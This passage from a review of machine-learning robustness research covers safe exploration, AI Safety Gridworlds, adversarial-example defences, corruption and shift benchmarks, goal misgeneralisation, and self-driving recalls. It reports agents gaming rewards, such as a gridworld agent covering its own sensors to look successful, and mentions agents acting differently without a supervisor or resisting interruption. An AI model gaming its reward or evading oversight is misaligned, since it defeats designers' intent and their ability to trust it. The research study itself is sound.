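One definition of safety in such schemes is that every action must be reversible. An environment is ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other. Most risky environments are not ergodic. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot take off again. García and Fernández describe a method by Moldovan and Abbeel that therefore allows only behaviour from which the agent can return to its starting point with at least the probability the user chooses. This probability is hard to set well, because a strict value rules out useful experiments and a lax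 one permits accidents. The method also depends on what the agent's description of its state includes. If a robot's description covers only its own position and condition, a trip in which it knocks someone over and then returns to its charger counts as reversible.

Trusted policy oversight uses a controller that the designers already trust and a model of the environment. It allows any action from which the controller could recover, so the designers don't need to define a safe region in advance. For example, the agent may dive towards the ground as long as the controller could pull out of the dive in time.

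This approach is only as safe as the model. Suppose a drone is descending at 20 metres per second, and the model assumes the controller can slow it by 10 metres per second every second. The predicted stopping distance is 20 metres, so a dive that leaves 22 metres passes the check. If a heavy load reduces the actual deceleration to 8 metres per second every second, the drone needs 25 metres and hits the ground. The designers may have tested the controller and the model thoroughly, but without the load.

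### Human oversight

The last approach is for the agent to ask a person before trying anything that might be dangerous. An agent that makes ten decisions a second and explores on 1% of them would ask 360 questions an hour, and many of its actions would be over before anyone could answer. Amodei and colleagues point out that this is the scalable oversight problem. The agent needs to judge which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something safe to do while it waits, which is harder for a helicopter than for a robot on the floor.

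In their survey, García and Fernández distinguish methods in which the agent asks for help from methods in which the teacher steps in unprompted. Asking takes less of the teacher's time, but it fails if the agent is confident and wrong, the failure the agenda describes under distributional shift. A teacher who steps in unprompted can catch such errors but has to watch the agent all the time.

The six routes did not solve safe exploration. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a guide to these methods, calls exploring within safety constraints "probably the most challenging objective" in reinforcement learning.

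### The proposed test environments

Amodei and colleagues proposed a suite of toy environments in which careless agents would come to harm. The dangers would have to be predictable enough for a clever agent to foresee. They would also have to vary, with some physical and some abstract, because an agent can do well in a single environment by memorising where the traps are. Autonomous helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already offered something similar, but each had its own peculiar dangers. The eventual goal was a single agent design that could learn to avoid catastrophe in every environment in the suite.

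Safe exploration remained a priority for at least one of the lead authors. In January 2017, *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (Amodei, 2017) presented reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift as problems to study in Universe, OpenAI's collection of games and other software for training agents. Researchers later built suites of environments specifically for safety research, including AI Safety Gridworlds and Safety Gym.

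### Where attackers appear

The 2016 agenda has no section on attackers. Amodei and colleagues mention them near the end, in a list of related problems that also includes privacy, fairness, transparency and policy. Two entries in the list, security and abuse, deal with attackers, and each is a single question with references. The security entry is about what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system, and the abuse entry is about how to prevent people from using such systems to attack or harm others. A footnote classifies a criminal fooling a face recognition system as a security problem and a criminal training a hacking system to break into a website as an abuse problem. Olah does not mention attackers in Google's announcement of the agenda.

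Research on attacks enters the main text in one place, the section on reward hacking. Some rewards depend on an abstract idea, such as whether a room is tidy, and designers may have to train a neural network to recognise it. Such networks are vulnerable to what the agenda calls adversarial counterexamples, now usually called adversarial examples. If the network scores pictures of the room, an agent might find an arrangement of objects that gets a very high score although the room is a mess. Because such errors bring high reward, the agent itself searches for them, and no hostile person is needed.

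Simple arithmetic shows why a search is so much more dangerous than chance. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the brightness of 10,000 pixels, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every pixel changes by 0.02, which is hard to see. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the reward typically moves by about 0.02. If each change goes in the direction that its weight favours, they all add up, and the reward rises by

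10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

This is a hundred times the typical effect of chance. The figure overstates what an agent in a real room could do by moving furniture, because the agent cannot set each pixel separately. But the agent can still search for anything the network scores too highly.

Amodei and colleagues propose "counterexample resistance" as one remedy. It would borrow methods from research on attacks, such as adversarial training, in which developers generate altered inputs and train the network to answer them correctly. They expected this to help only partly, because a reward can also fail without the network being fooled. They also propose making the reward function an agent that looks for situations the system rates highly but a person would rate poorly.

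Methods for safe exploration would not also have protected against attacks. In the stain example, the worst case is the worst result of an action, assuming the robot sees the outlet correctly. If an attacker made the outlet look like bare wall, even a cautious robot would not know to avoid it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues more generally that risk-sensitive methods can protect an agent against chance disturbances such as sensor noise, but that the agent may still fail when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs.

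### Did the definition of safety exclude attackers?

This arrangement may be due to Amodei and colleagues defining their subject as accidents, which come from errors in design. An attack doesn't fit naturally into any of the design stages that the sorting rule distinguishes. The introduction supports this explanation, because in it they write that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", and then set these topics aside to discuss accidents.

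The 2016 agenda cites an alternative to its own classification, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016; first appeared in 2015), which divides research on robust AI by the ways a system may fail to perform as desired. Its four areas are verification, validity, security and control. Security means preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties", and it ranks equally with the others. Classifying problems by type of failure therefore made room for attackers, who had no obvious place in the agenda's list of design errors.

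People close to the agenda also distinguished accidents from hostile acts. Earlier in 2016, Karnofsky had divided the main risks into misuse and accidents in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and he later added a link to the agenda for readers interested in the technical problems. Four of the agenda's authors advised his organisation, so they probably knew this division, though they may not have taken it from him. He used "misuse" to mean powerful technology in the wrong hands, which the agenda calls abuse. Fooling another person's face recognition system does not clearly fit either of his categories.

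But attacks could have fit the agenda's definition of an accident. A classifier that an attacker can fool with a sticker does something its designers did not intend, and one could fairly call that poor design. Altered pictures could also have counted as a kind of distributional shift. In February 2017, eight months after the agenda, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* called such inputs "a concrete problem in AI safety". The post argued that even simple algorithms can already behave in ways their designers do not intend, which is very close to the agenda's definition. None of the agenda's authors wrote the post, but Schulman worked at OpenAI, and Amodei had joined by then.

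The existence of a separate research community does not fully explain why the agenda left out attacks either. Security researchers had studied attacks on machine learning for years, but safe exploration and distributional shift also had large literatures, and each has a full section in the agenda. Personal interest may have mattered more. In Conn's transcript, Amodei names internet security, fairness and economic effects as concerns that everyone agrees are worth addressing, and says that researchers differ in which they want to work on. Leaving attacks out was consistent with the agenda's definition of an accident, but the definition does not show that the authors thought attacks were unimportant.

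Their other statements suggest the opposite. Amodei and colleagues write that research on the related problems has "both urgency and great promise" and expect it to overlap with their own. Steinhardt and Amodei later joined Brundage, Avin and colleagues in writing *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on hostile uses of the technology. Still, none of the 2016 agenda's proposed experiments includes an attacker, so a research group that used it as a list of projects would have had to look elsewhere for work on security.

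## 2017 to 2021: Results that changed how robustness was studied

The 2016 agenda had asked for a suite of small environments with varied dangers. In November 2017, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published one in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The suite covered safe exploration and distributional shift, and it also gave the agent an opponent, which none of the agenda's experiments had done.

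### AI Safety Gridworlds

Each gridworld is a board of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent moves one cell at a time and usually loses 1 point per step. In several environments it gains 50 points for reaching a goal, and every episode ends within 100 steps. Leike and colleagues meant the gridworlds as minimal checks, since an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a small board is unlikely to behave safely in a factory.

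"AI Safety Gridworlds" scores agents with two functions. The reward function gives the points the agent learns from. The performance function, which the agent never sees, measures what the designers want. In one environment, the agent has to water tomato plants. Its reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered to it, and its performance is the number that really are watered. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, it sees no dry tomatoes, so it gets the full reward while the plants dry out.

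Leike and colleagues call a problem a specification problem when the two functions differ, as they do here, because the designers have specified the wrong reward. If the functions are identical, they call it a robustness problem, because the reward is correct but something makes it hard to earn. Their four specification problems are resistance to interruption, side effects, behaving differently when no supervisor is present, and reward gaming (their name for reward hacking). Their four robustness problems are self-modification, distributional shift, adversaries, and safe exploration.

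This division resembles the 2016 agenda's distinction between a wrong objective and a right objective with wrong beliefs, but it also covers attackers, who can make even a well-designed reward hard to obtain. Under this division, distributional shift, dangerous exploration and deliberate attack are all robustness problems.

Leike and colleagues trained two recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. They ran each algorithm 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the results are somewhat flattering. On side effects, the absent supervisor and reward gaming, both algorithms earned high rewards while performing badly. The robustness problems gave these results:

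| Problem | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | After training, the bridge across a lava lake moves by one cell | Average scores of −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C |
| Safe exploration | A robot that breaks in water has to cross an island | Both algorithms learned the route, but entered the water more than 100 times |
| Adversaries | An opponent predicts which of two boxes the agent will choose and puts the reward in the other | A2C did almost as well as possible, while Rainbow ended up doing badly |
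| Self-modification | A flask of whisky is worth 5 points but makes 90% of later actions random | Rainbow drank it, and a variant with a different learning rule did not |

When the bridge in the lava world moved by only one cell, some trained agents ran straight at the lava and others bumped into a wall for the whole episode, which scores −100. On the island, the agents received their distance from the water at every step, but neither algorithm could treat it as a limit. Their final behaviour was good, so the failure is visible only in how often they entered the water during learning.

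Against the opponent, Rainbow walked into a wall until one of its random exploratory moves took it to a box. This made it unpredictable, but only until the training schedule had cut random moves to 1%.

Leike and colleagues suggest that specification problems should perhaps have priority over robustness problems, because an agent earns more reward by becoming more robust but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. Their own results are a reason to doubt this. The incentive to become robust depends on rewards the agent receives during training, and an agent trained with the bridge in one place receives none for coping with a bridge in another. The incentive did work on the island, but the robot had to fall into the water to learn from it.

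The Robustness section of the 2021 agenda does not cite the gridworlds, although researchers still use them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) runs language models in text versions of the gridworlds and keeps their division into robustness and specification.

### The small-norm threat model

A much larger body of research dealt with attacks on image classifiers. Most of it used the same threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker receives a random image from the ordinary data and may change it slightly. He wins if the model then misclassifies it. In symbols, he replaces the image x with x + δ, and the rule is

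‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The left side is a norm, a measure of the size of the change, and ε is a fixed limit. Researchers used several norms, which can disagree widely. The table compares two changes to a grey image of 10,000 pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1:

| Norm | What it measures | Every pixel changes by 0.02 | 100 white pixels turn black |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any one pixel | 0.02 | 1 |
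| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | 2 | 10 |
| ℓ0 | Number of changed pixels | 10,000 | 100 |

A common limit was an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031, which allows each pixel to change by about 8 brightness levels out of 256. The faint change to every pixel stays within this limit and is hard to see. The black patch exceeds it by a factor of about 32, although it leaves 99% of the image unchanged.

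Under this threat model, a classifier's adversarial robustness is the share of test images that it still gets right after the worst permitted change. Finding the worst change exactly is generally too hard, so researchers run an attack program and count the images on which the attack fails. If the attack is weak, the classifier looks more robust than it is.

### Published defences that failed

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how large this error could be. They examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The papers reported that these defences resisted an attacker with full access to the model, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Athalye and colleagues evaluated each defence within the limits its own paper set on the attacker.

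Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in each part of the input would affect the model's error, and standard attack programs use it as a guide. These defences made the gradient useless for this purpose, sometimes by accident, so the programs failed to find inputs that fooled the model, even though such inputs still existed. Using programs that could work despite unhelpful gradients, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

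The six defences had accuracies of 0% to 9% under the new attacks. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits, an easier task than photographs. Athalye and colleagues report that its basic principle has 0% accuracy, and they attribute the remaining accuracy to imperfections that made their attack fail.

The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, which means training on altered images. One of them classified 47% of images correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and the new tests did not contradict its developers' claims. An ordinary model gets about 95% of the same pictures right when it is not attacked. Adversarial training was also hard to apply to large image collections, and a model trained against changes measured by one norm had only limited protection against changes measured by another.

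Athalye and colleagues list signs of a faulty evaluation. For example, an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because it can replace the whole image. If a paper reports that such an attack sometimes fails, its attack program is at fault. More broadly, defenses are hard to evaluate because a defender has to show that no successful attack exists, while a critic needs to find only one. After this study, a high score against standard attack programs was poor evidence of security.

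The 2021 agenda cites the study in its section on adversarial robustness, as evidence that defences were struggling to keep up with attacks.

### Tiny changes and real attackers

A defence that passed a proper test might still have been of little practical use. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked at more than fifty papers that used the small-norm rules, many of which cited security as their motive. They then searched for a real product or service whose attackers would need a change too small for anyone to notice. They found no convincing case, because real attackers usually have more freedom:

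- Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but his viewers will put up with cropped edges or a large border.
- A spammer or a malware author can write something new from scratch, as long as it still delivers the advertisement or does the damage.
- People banned from a building can wear any disguise that does not make the guards suspicious.
- A thief with a stolen phone can show its face recognition system anything at all.

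A popular example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Signs also blow down in storms, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs on them, so the car has to cope with these situations even if nobody attacks it. The 2021 agenda reused the sign on a shirt as an example of a rare event.

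Small norms are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture of black and white stripes one pixel to the side is hardly visible, but it flips each pixel at the edge of a stripe between black and white. A defence can therefore do well against small-norm changes and fail against a change that matters no more to a person. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within the norm limit it was designed for. Its accuracy was 0% when they altered only the background and left the digit readable.

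An attacker may not need to alter anything. He can submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong, and many defences made this easier because they raised the error rate on ordinary images. Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an undefended model gets 95% of ordinary images and 0% of attacked ones right, while a defended model gets 85% and 45% right. If attackers supply a share q of all images, the defended model makes fewer errors overall when

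85(1 − q) + 45q > 95(1 − q)

This is true if q is greater than 10/55, or about 18%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of real models in which one defence was worthwhile only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs, and another was never the best choice. Even these figures assume that the attacker obeys the small-norm rules.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument. He wrote in a separate passage that the total number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find them and repeatedly exploit them. On this view, a model with more ordinary errors could still be safer if its errors are hard to exploit. He also defended small-norm experiments as basic research into how networks work.

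Goodfellow had helped to introduce the small-norm contest as a toy problem. It was easy to score because a tiny change to a picture should not affect what it shows, so the correct answer stays the same. Researchers hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 the best ones had not. In the 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Gilmer's paper where they recommend a broader definition of adversarial robustness.

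### Common corruptions

Small-norm attacks had become so popular that many papers used "robustness" to mean resistance to them, as Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, observed. They studied damage that occurs without an attacker, such as snow, blur and poor image compression. They also gave the two kinds of robustness separate definitions. If f is the classifier, x an image and y its correct label, then

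corruption robustness = average, over common corruptions c, of P(f(c(x)) = y)

adversarial robustness = minimum, over permitted changes δ, of P(f(x + δ) = y)

A classifier that handles 14 kinds of damage perfectly and always fails on the fifteenth has an average accuracy of 93% and a minimum of 0%. The average is a sensible measure for a camera in changing weather, because the weather doesn't depend on the classifier's weaknesses. It would be misleading for a classifier under attack, because the attacker would use the fifteenth kind every time.

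Hendrycks and Dietterich created the dataset ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers were supposed to test networks on these corruptions but not train on them, because the aim was to measure how a network performs on kinds of damage that were absent from its training.

ResNet-50 appeared more robust than AlexNet, a network from 2012, by one measure and slightly less robust by another. On clean pictures, AlexNet misclassified 43.5% and the newer ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9%. On corrupted pictures, ResNet-50's error was on average 76.7% of AlexNet's, but the increase in error caused by the corruption was 105% of AlexNet's.

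A new network can make fewer errors on corrupted pictures than an old one even if corruption raises its error rate by more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that corruption raises the old network's error rate from 40% to 80% and the new one's from 24% to 66%. The new network's error rate on corrupted pictures is lower, but it rose by 42 percentage points, compared with 40 for the old one. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks had become more accurate in general, while their robustness to corruption had barely changed.

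They also made short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. When an object gradually changed size, the network ResNet-18 had a 15.6% chance of changing its answer between neighbouring frames, or four to five changes on average in a 30-frame sequence. Nobody had chosen the frames to confuse it.

Some design changes did help. In one family of networks, a larger version reduced the average corruption error from 68.2% to 62.2% of AlexNet's, and the increase in error caused by corruption also fell. A defense against small-norm attacks made a classifier's answers about 40% less likely to change from frame to frame, even though other researchers had already broken the defense. Protection against attacks and stability under ordinary disturbances are therefore related, but one can improve a great deal without the other.

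The benchmark gives every type of corruption the same weight, although a real camera might be used in fog every week and never behind frosted glass. Its average can therefore be used to compare networks, but not to predict how often one will fail in use. The 2021 agenda cites the paper as an existing benchmark in its section on rare events.

### Confidence under distributional shift

The 2016 agenda called for models that perform well on unfamiliar data and detect when they do not. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, cited the agenda and tested how well models do the second. For images, they used 80 distortions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had introduced. They also tested models on genetic data, online advertisements and posts from internet discussion groups.

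They measured calibration with a quantity called expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts a model's predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

For example, suppose a model makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 90% and gets 80% of them right. It makes another 400 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 55% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

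With every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions grew stronger. The standard correction at the time was temperature scaling, which uses held-out data to make a trained model's confidence more or less extreme. It worked well on ordinary test data and under slight distortion, but calibration error rose considerably under strong distortion. On the advertising data, where Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the categories, temperature scaling made the model's probabilities worse.

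The most reliable method overall was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks, but five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better under moderate or strong distortion, so the improvement did not come simply from having more adjustable numbers. Another method did best on handwritten digits but was hard to get working on larger datasets, so success on simple pictures did not reliably predict success elsewhere.

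This partly answered whether disagreement between several copies of a network would reveal uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, a question Amodei and colleagues had left open in 2016. The 2019 ensembles used the full dataset for each copy instead of random resamples. They helped, but their calibration also declined under shift. In a separate test on digits, most methods remained highly confident when the pictures came from a different dataset.

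The 2021 agenda cites this study under calibration, which is part of Monitoring. This puts two papers that used largely the same distorted images in different categories, because one measured the accuracy of models' answers and the other measured how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

### Shifts from real use

Artificial distortions are easy to control, but a model that withstands them may still fail on the changes that occur in use. One training method that helped on a standard image dataset consistently reduced performance on satellite images. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) therefore worked with specialists in several fields to assemble *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts. The paper first appeared in December 2020 and was published at a conference in 2021.

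The datasets cover two situations, and some datasets combine both. In domain generalisation, the model is applied to data from a source absent from training, such as a new hospital. In subpopulation shift, every group appears in training but the proportions change, and the usual aim is to improve performance on the group where the model does worst. The cleaning robot would be a case of domain generalisation if its training data included no factory cases, or of subpopulation shift if it included only a few.

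The table gives four of the results as percentages of correct answers. The last column is the best result from three existing training methods for coping with distributional shift:

| Task | Shift | No shift | With shift | With shift, best special method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Recognising toxic comments | The worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
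| Identifying land use from satellites | Later years, and the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Completing computer code | New software projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

The special methods helped substantially only with detecting toxic comments, and even there they left a large gap. On other tasks they mostly did no better than ordinary training, and sometimes did much worse. On cell images, one method reduced accuracy from 29.9% to 8.2%.

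Some or all of a drop in accuracy may come from harder test examples rather than from the shift. A model trained on European wheat fields may do badly in North America because the plants there are closer together and harder to tell apart, in which case a model trained on local pictures would struggle too. Where they could, Koh and colleagues trained a second model partly on data from the new source and tested both models on the same examples. The land-use figures have this control but the tumour figures do not, so part of the 22.9-point drop for tumours may come from a harder test. The tumour results also varied by several points between training runs.

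For WILDS, Koh and colleagues kept only datasets on which ordinary models lost a lot of accuracy. They left out some real shifts that reduced accuracy only a little, including a change of location for a system that recognises objects on the road. WILDS therefore shows that real shifts can be serious, but not how often they are. Koh and colleagues also chose problems that a model could plausibly solve from its training data, which excludes most unprecedented events.

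The 2021 agenda cites WILDS beside the corruption benchmark in its section on rare events, where it asks for more extreme tests.

### Safety Gym

In November 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a benchmark for research on safe exploration. Its creators were Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who was also a lead author of the 2016 agenda. Their paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, said that developers trained most agents in simulation. The three expected this to change because simulators have trouble reproducing some things, such as how people and AI systems interact.

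Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state the problem. The designer records damage as a cost, separate from the reward, and the agent has to

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ limit

The robot can clean a stain with a dry cloth for 5 points or with a wet mop for 10. The mop has a 1% chance of causing a short circuit, which now earns no points and has a cost of 1. Mopping a stain therefore has an expected reward of 9.9 and an expected cost of 0.01. If the limit is an average cost of 0.002 per stain, the robot can mop one stain in five and must use the cloth on the rest. The designer no longer has to decide how many points a short circuit is worth, but she does have to choose the limit, and this one still permits about two short circuits per 1,000 stains.

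In Safety Gym, simulated robots called Point, Car and Doggo move across a flat area towards a goal and incur a cost when they enter a dangerous place or hit something. The environments are continuous and much more complex than the gridworlds. Ray and colleagues tested both ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning algorithms. According to Neurohive's trade-press report *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithms easily solved the simplest environments but not the hardest.

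The benchmark also introduced the average cost over the whole training run as a measure of safety during learning. Suppose two robots end up equally careful, but one had 50 collisions during training and the other had 5,000. The average over training would reflect this difference, which a test of the finished robots would miss. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes this measure as directly tied to safe outcomes, but notes that many algorithm comparisons use only the final agent's reward and cost.

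OpenAI's announcement of Safety Gym (2019) gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without experiencing any. A constraint alone cannot achieve this, because an agent that starts with no knowledge of what is dangerous finds out by violating the constraint. García and Fernández had described this difficulty before the 2016 agenda. Safety Gym let researchers count accidents and compare algorithms by them, but a real car would need some other source of knowledge before its first drive.

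*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers Safety Gym and the gridworlds among the field's popular benchmarks. The 2021 agenda's Robustness section does not cite either of them.

### Agents that keep their skill but pursue the wrong goal

The agents in the lava world became incompetent when their surroundings changed, whereas *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) described agents that remained competent but pursued the wrong goal. The first version of the paper came out in May 2021, four months before the second agenda.

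Their main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, apparently because it had learned to go right.

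The training levels varied in ways other than the coin's position, because the game generates their layout automatically. The agent learned from this variety to handle new obstacles, but not to look for the coin. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. To use this remedy, a designer has to know which feature to vary, which in this case means noticing that the coin is always on the right.

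They found similar behaviour in mazes. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In another game, only opening chests earned points, and each chest needed a key. An agent trained where keys were scarce collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, even when there were twice as many keys as chests.

A further experiment shows that whether an agent has learned the wrong goal depends partly on what the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so this choice is an error only if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines.

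Langosco and colleagues formally defined goal misgeneralisation to separate these cases from ordinary incompetence. An agent undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour is more probable for a system pursuing some goal than for one pursuing none. An agent that gets stuck against a wall would normally fail the second condition. The distinction is important for safety because a competent agent can use its skill to reach harmful situations that an incompetent one would never get to.

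This is a robustness problem by the gridworld test, since the reward function was correct. But the argument that agents have an incentive to overcome robustness problems does not apply here, because running to the right earned the full reward on every training level. The agent could not have earned more by learning to pursue the coin.

The terminology was unsettled in 2021. The first version of the paper used the term "objective robustness" failures, and in a post about the experiments, Koch, Langosco and colleagues mentioned competing definitions of that term. They later adopted "goal misgeneralisation" from other researchers. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) still classifies the phenomenon as a subset of robustness failures, and it acknowledges that many of its examples were built to show the effect and so provide little evidence of how common it is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via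 Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that the failure is less likely with some training methods that seek out the environments where an agent's score falls furthest below the best possible score.

The 2021 agenda cites the first version in its section on rare events, under the heading of competent errors. The agenda's own example is a digital assistant that can pay for a flight with a credit card but books one to the wrong city.

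## 2021: Robustness as withstanding rare events and attacks

The 2021 agenda groups its problems by what a solution would do about a hazard. The 2016 agenda grouped its problems by where in the design process things went wrong, so attacks had no obvious place in it. Hendrycks and colleagues explain the 2021 grouping only in a footnote to an appendix.

### The risk formula as a sorting rule

The footnote multiplies a hazard's prevalence, exposure to it and the harm it does, and illustrates these factors with the fan, the warning sign and the young adult on a wet floor. Alignment has no counterpart in that example, but another example, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), could include it. A chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals, move away from populated areas, or give its workers protective clothing. Alignment is like the choice of chemicals, because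 it makes the system itself less hazardous. Distance reduces exposure, as Monitoring does, and protective clothing reduces vulnerability, as Robustness does.

An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a city has 200 stop signs that are hard to interpret. Self-driving cars pass each of them 50 times a month without supervision and mishandle 1% of these encounters. If every mistake does equal harm, the share of mishandled encounters can serve as the third factor:

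| Change | Odd signs | Unsupervised encounters per sign | Share mishandled | Mistakes per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 50 | 1% | 100 |
| Better recognition (Robustness) | 200 | 50 | 0.5% | 50 |
| A monitor passes half the encounters to a remote operator (Monitoring) | 200 | 25 | 1% | 50 |
| The city replaces half the signs (like the fan) | 100 | 50 | 1% | 50 |
| Better recognition and a monitor | 200 | 25 | 0.5% | 25 |

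Halving either vulnerability or exposure halves the risk, and halving both cuts it to a quarter. But this holds only if the monitor's choice of encounters is unrelated to where the cars go wrong. If it sends the operator signs that look strange while the cars mostly misjudge signs that look ordinary, the operator might prevent only 20 of the 100 mistakes. If it recognised the cars' weak spots, the operator might prevent 90. Hendrycks and Mazeika accordingly call their version of the equation "notional" and write that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". They also say that Systemic Safety reduces all three factors, so the categories do not match the factors one to one.

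The formula probably did not produce the categories. An early version of the agenda already had all four, but its footnote included only exposure and harm, and no fan.

Hendrycks and Mazeika define a threat, such as an attacker, as a hazard "with intent to exploit a vulnerability". Robustness can therefore cover both hazards without intent, such as storms, and deliberate attacks. The agenda treats these as separate problems.

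### The Flash Crash

The first of the two, "Black Swan and Tail Risk Robustness", begins with the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share indices suddenly dropped by 9%. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* puts the loss at over a trillion dollars within 30 minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues write that automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and created a feedback loop.

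*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, gives a more complicated account. Citing the regulators' report, it describes a large trader whose program was to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". Such a rule can accelerate its own selling, because higher volume makes the program sell faster, even if other firms are only passing the same contracts back and forth. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes as prices fell. The exchange then halted trading in the futures for five seconds, after which their price stabilised and, within about 25 minutes, nearly returned to its earlier level.

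"Overreacted" may be the wrong word for the fastest traders, because Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had on the three previous days. An early version of their study concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made the price swings worse. Both findings can be right, since traders who respond as usual to an extraordinary amount of selling can still amplify it.

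The crash also fits more than one category. The selling program followed its rule, but its objective was wrong by the 2016 agenda's test because it left out the price. The five-second halt was a fail-safe, which the 2021 agenda discusses under Monitoring. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can turn a disturbance into a disaster, but it provides little evidence of how learned models behave in rare conditions, because the program followed a fixed rule and was not trained.

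### Stop signs and the long tail

Stop signs are a better example of the problem for learned models. They can be tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel. Drivers should also ignore some of them, such as one that a traffic officer is holding upside down or one attached to an open gate or a raised toll barrier. The car must therefore both recognise the sign and work out whether it applies.

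Tesla's engineers had run into similar cases. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a summary of a talk by the company's AI chief, Andrej Karpathy, mentions stop signs waved by construction workers or hanging off school buses. The cars had particular trouble with signs behind foliage. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that large datasets are not enough, because models trained on petabytes of driving data still failed in rare road situations.

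Five years later, such situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. They had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall over cars that drove past ramp-closure signs.

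A known problem can also continue after a repair. Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin had driven past stopped school buses with their stop arms out, and the company finished installing corrective software in November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that, a year later, the US road-safety regulator began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it. The fix did not necessarily make things worse, because the number of reports also depends on how many cars are on the road and how closely people watch them.

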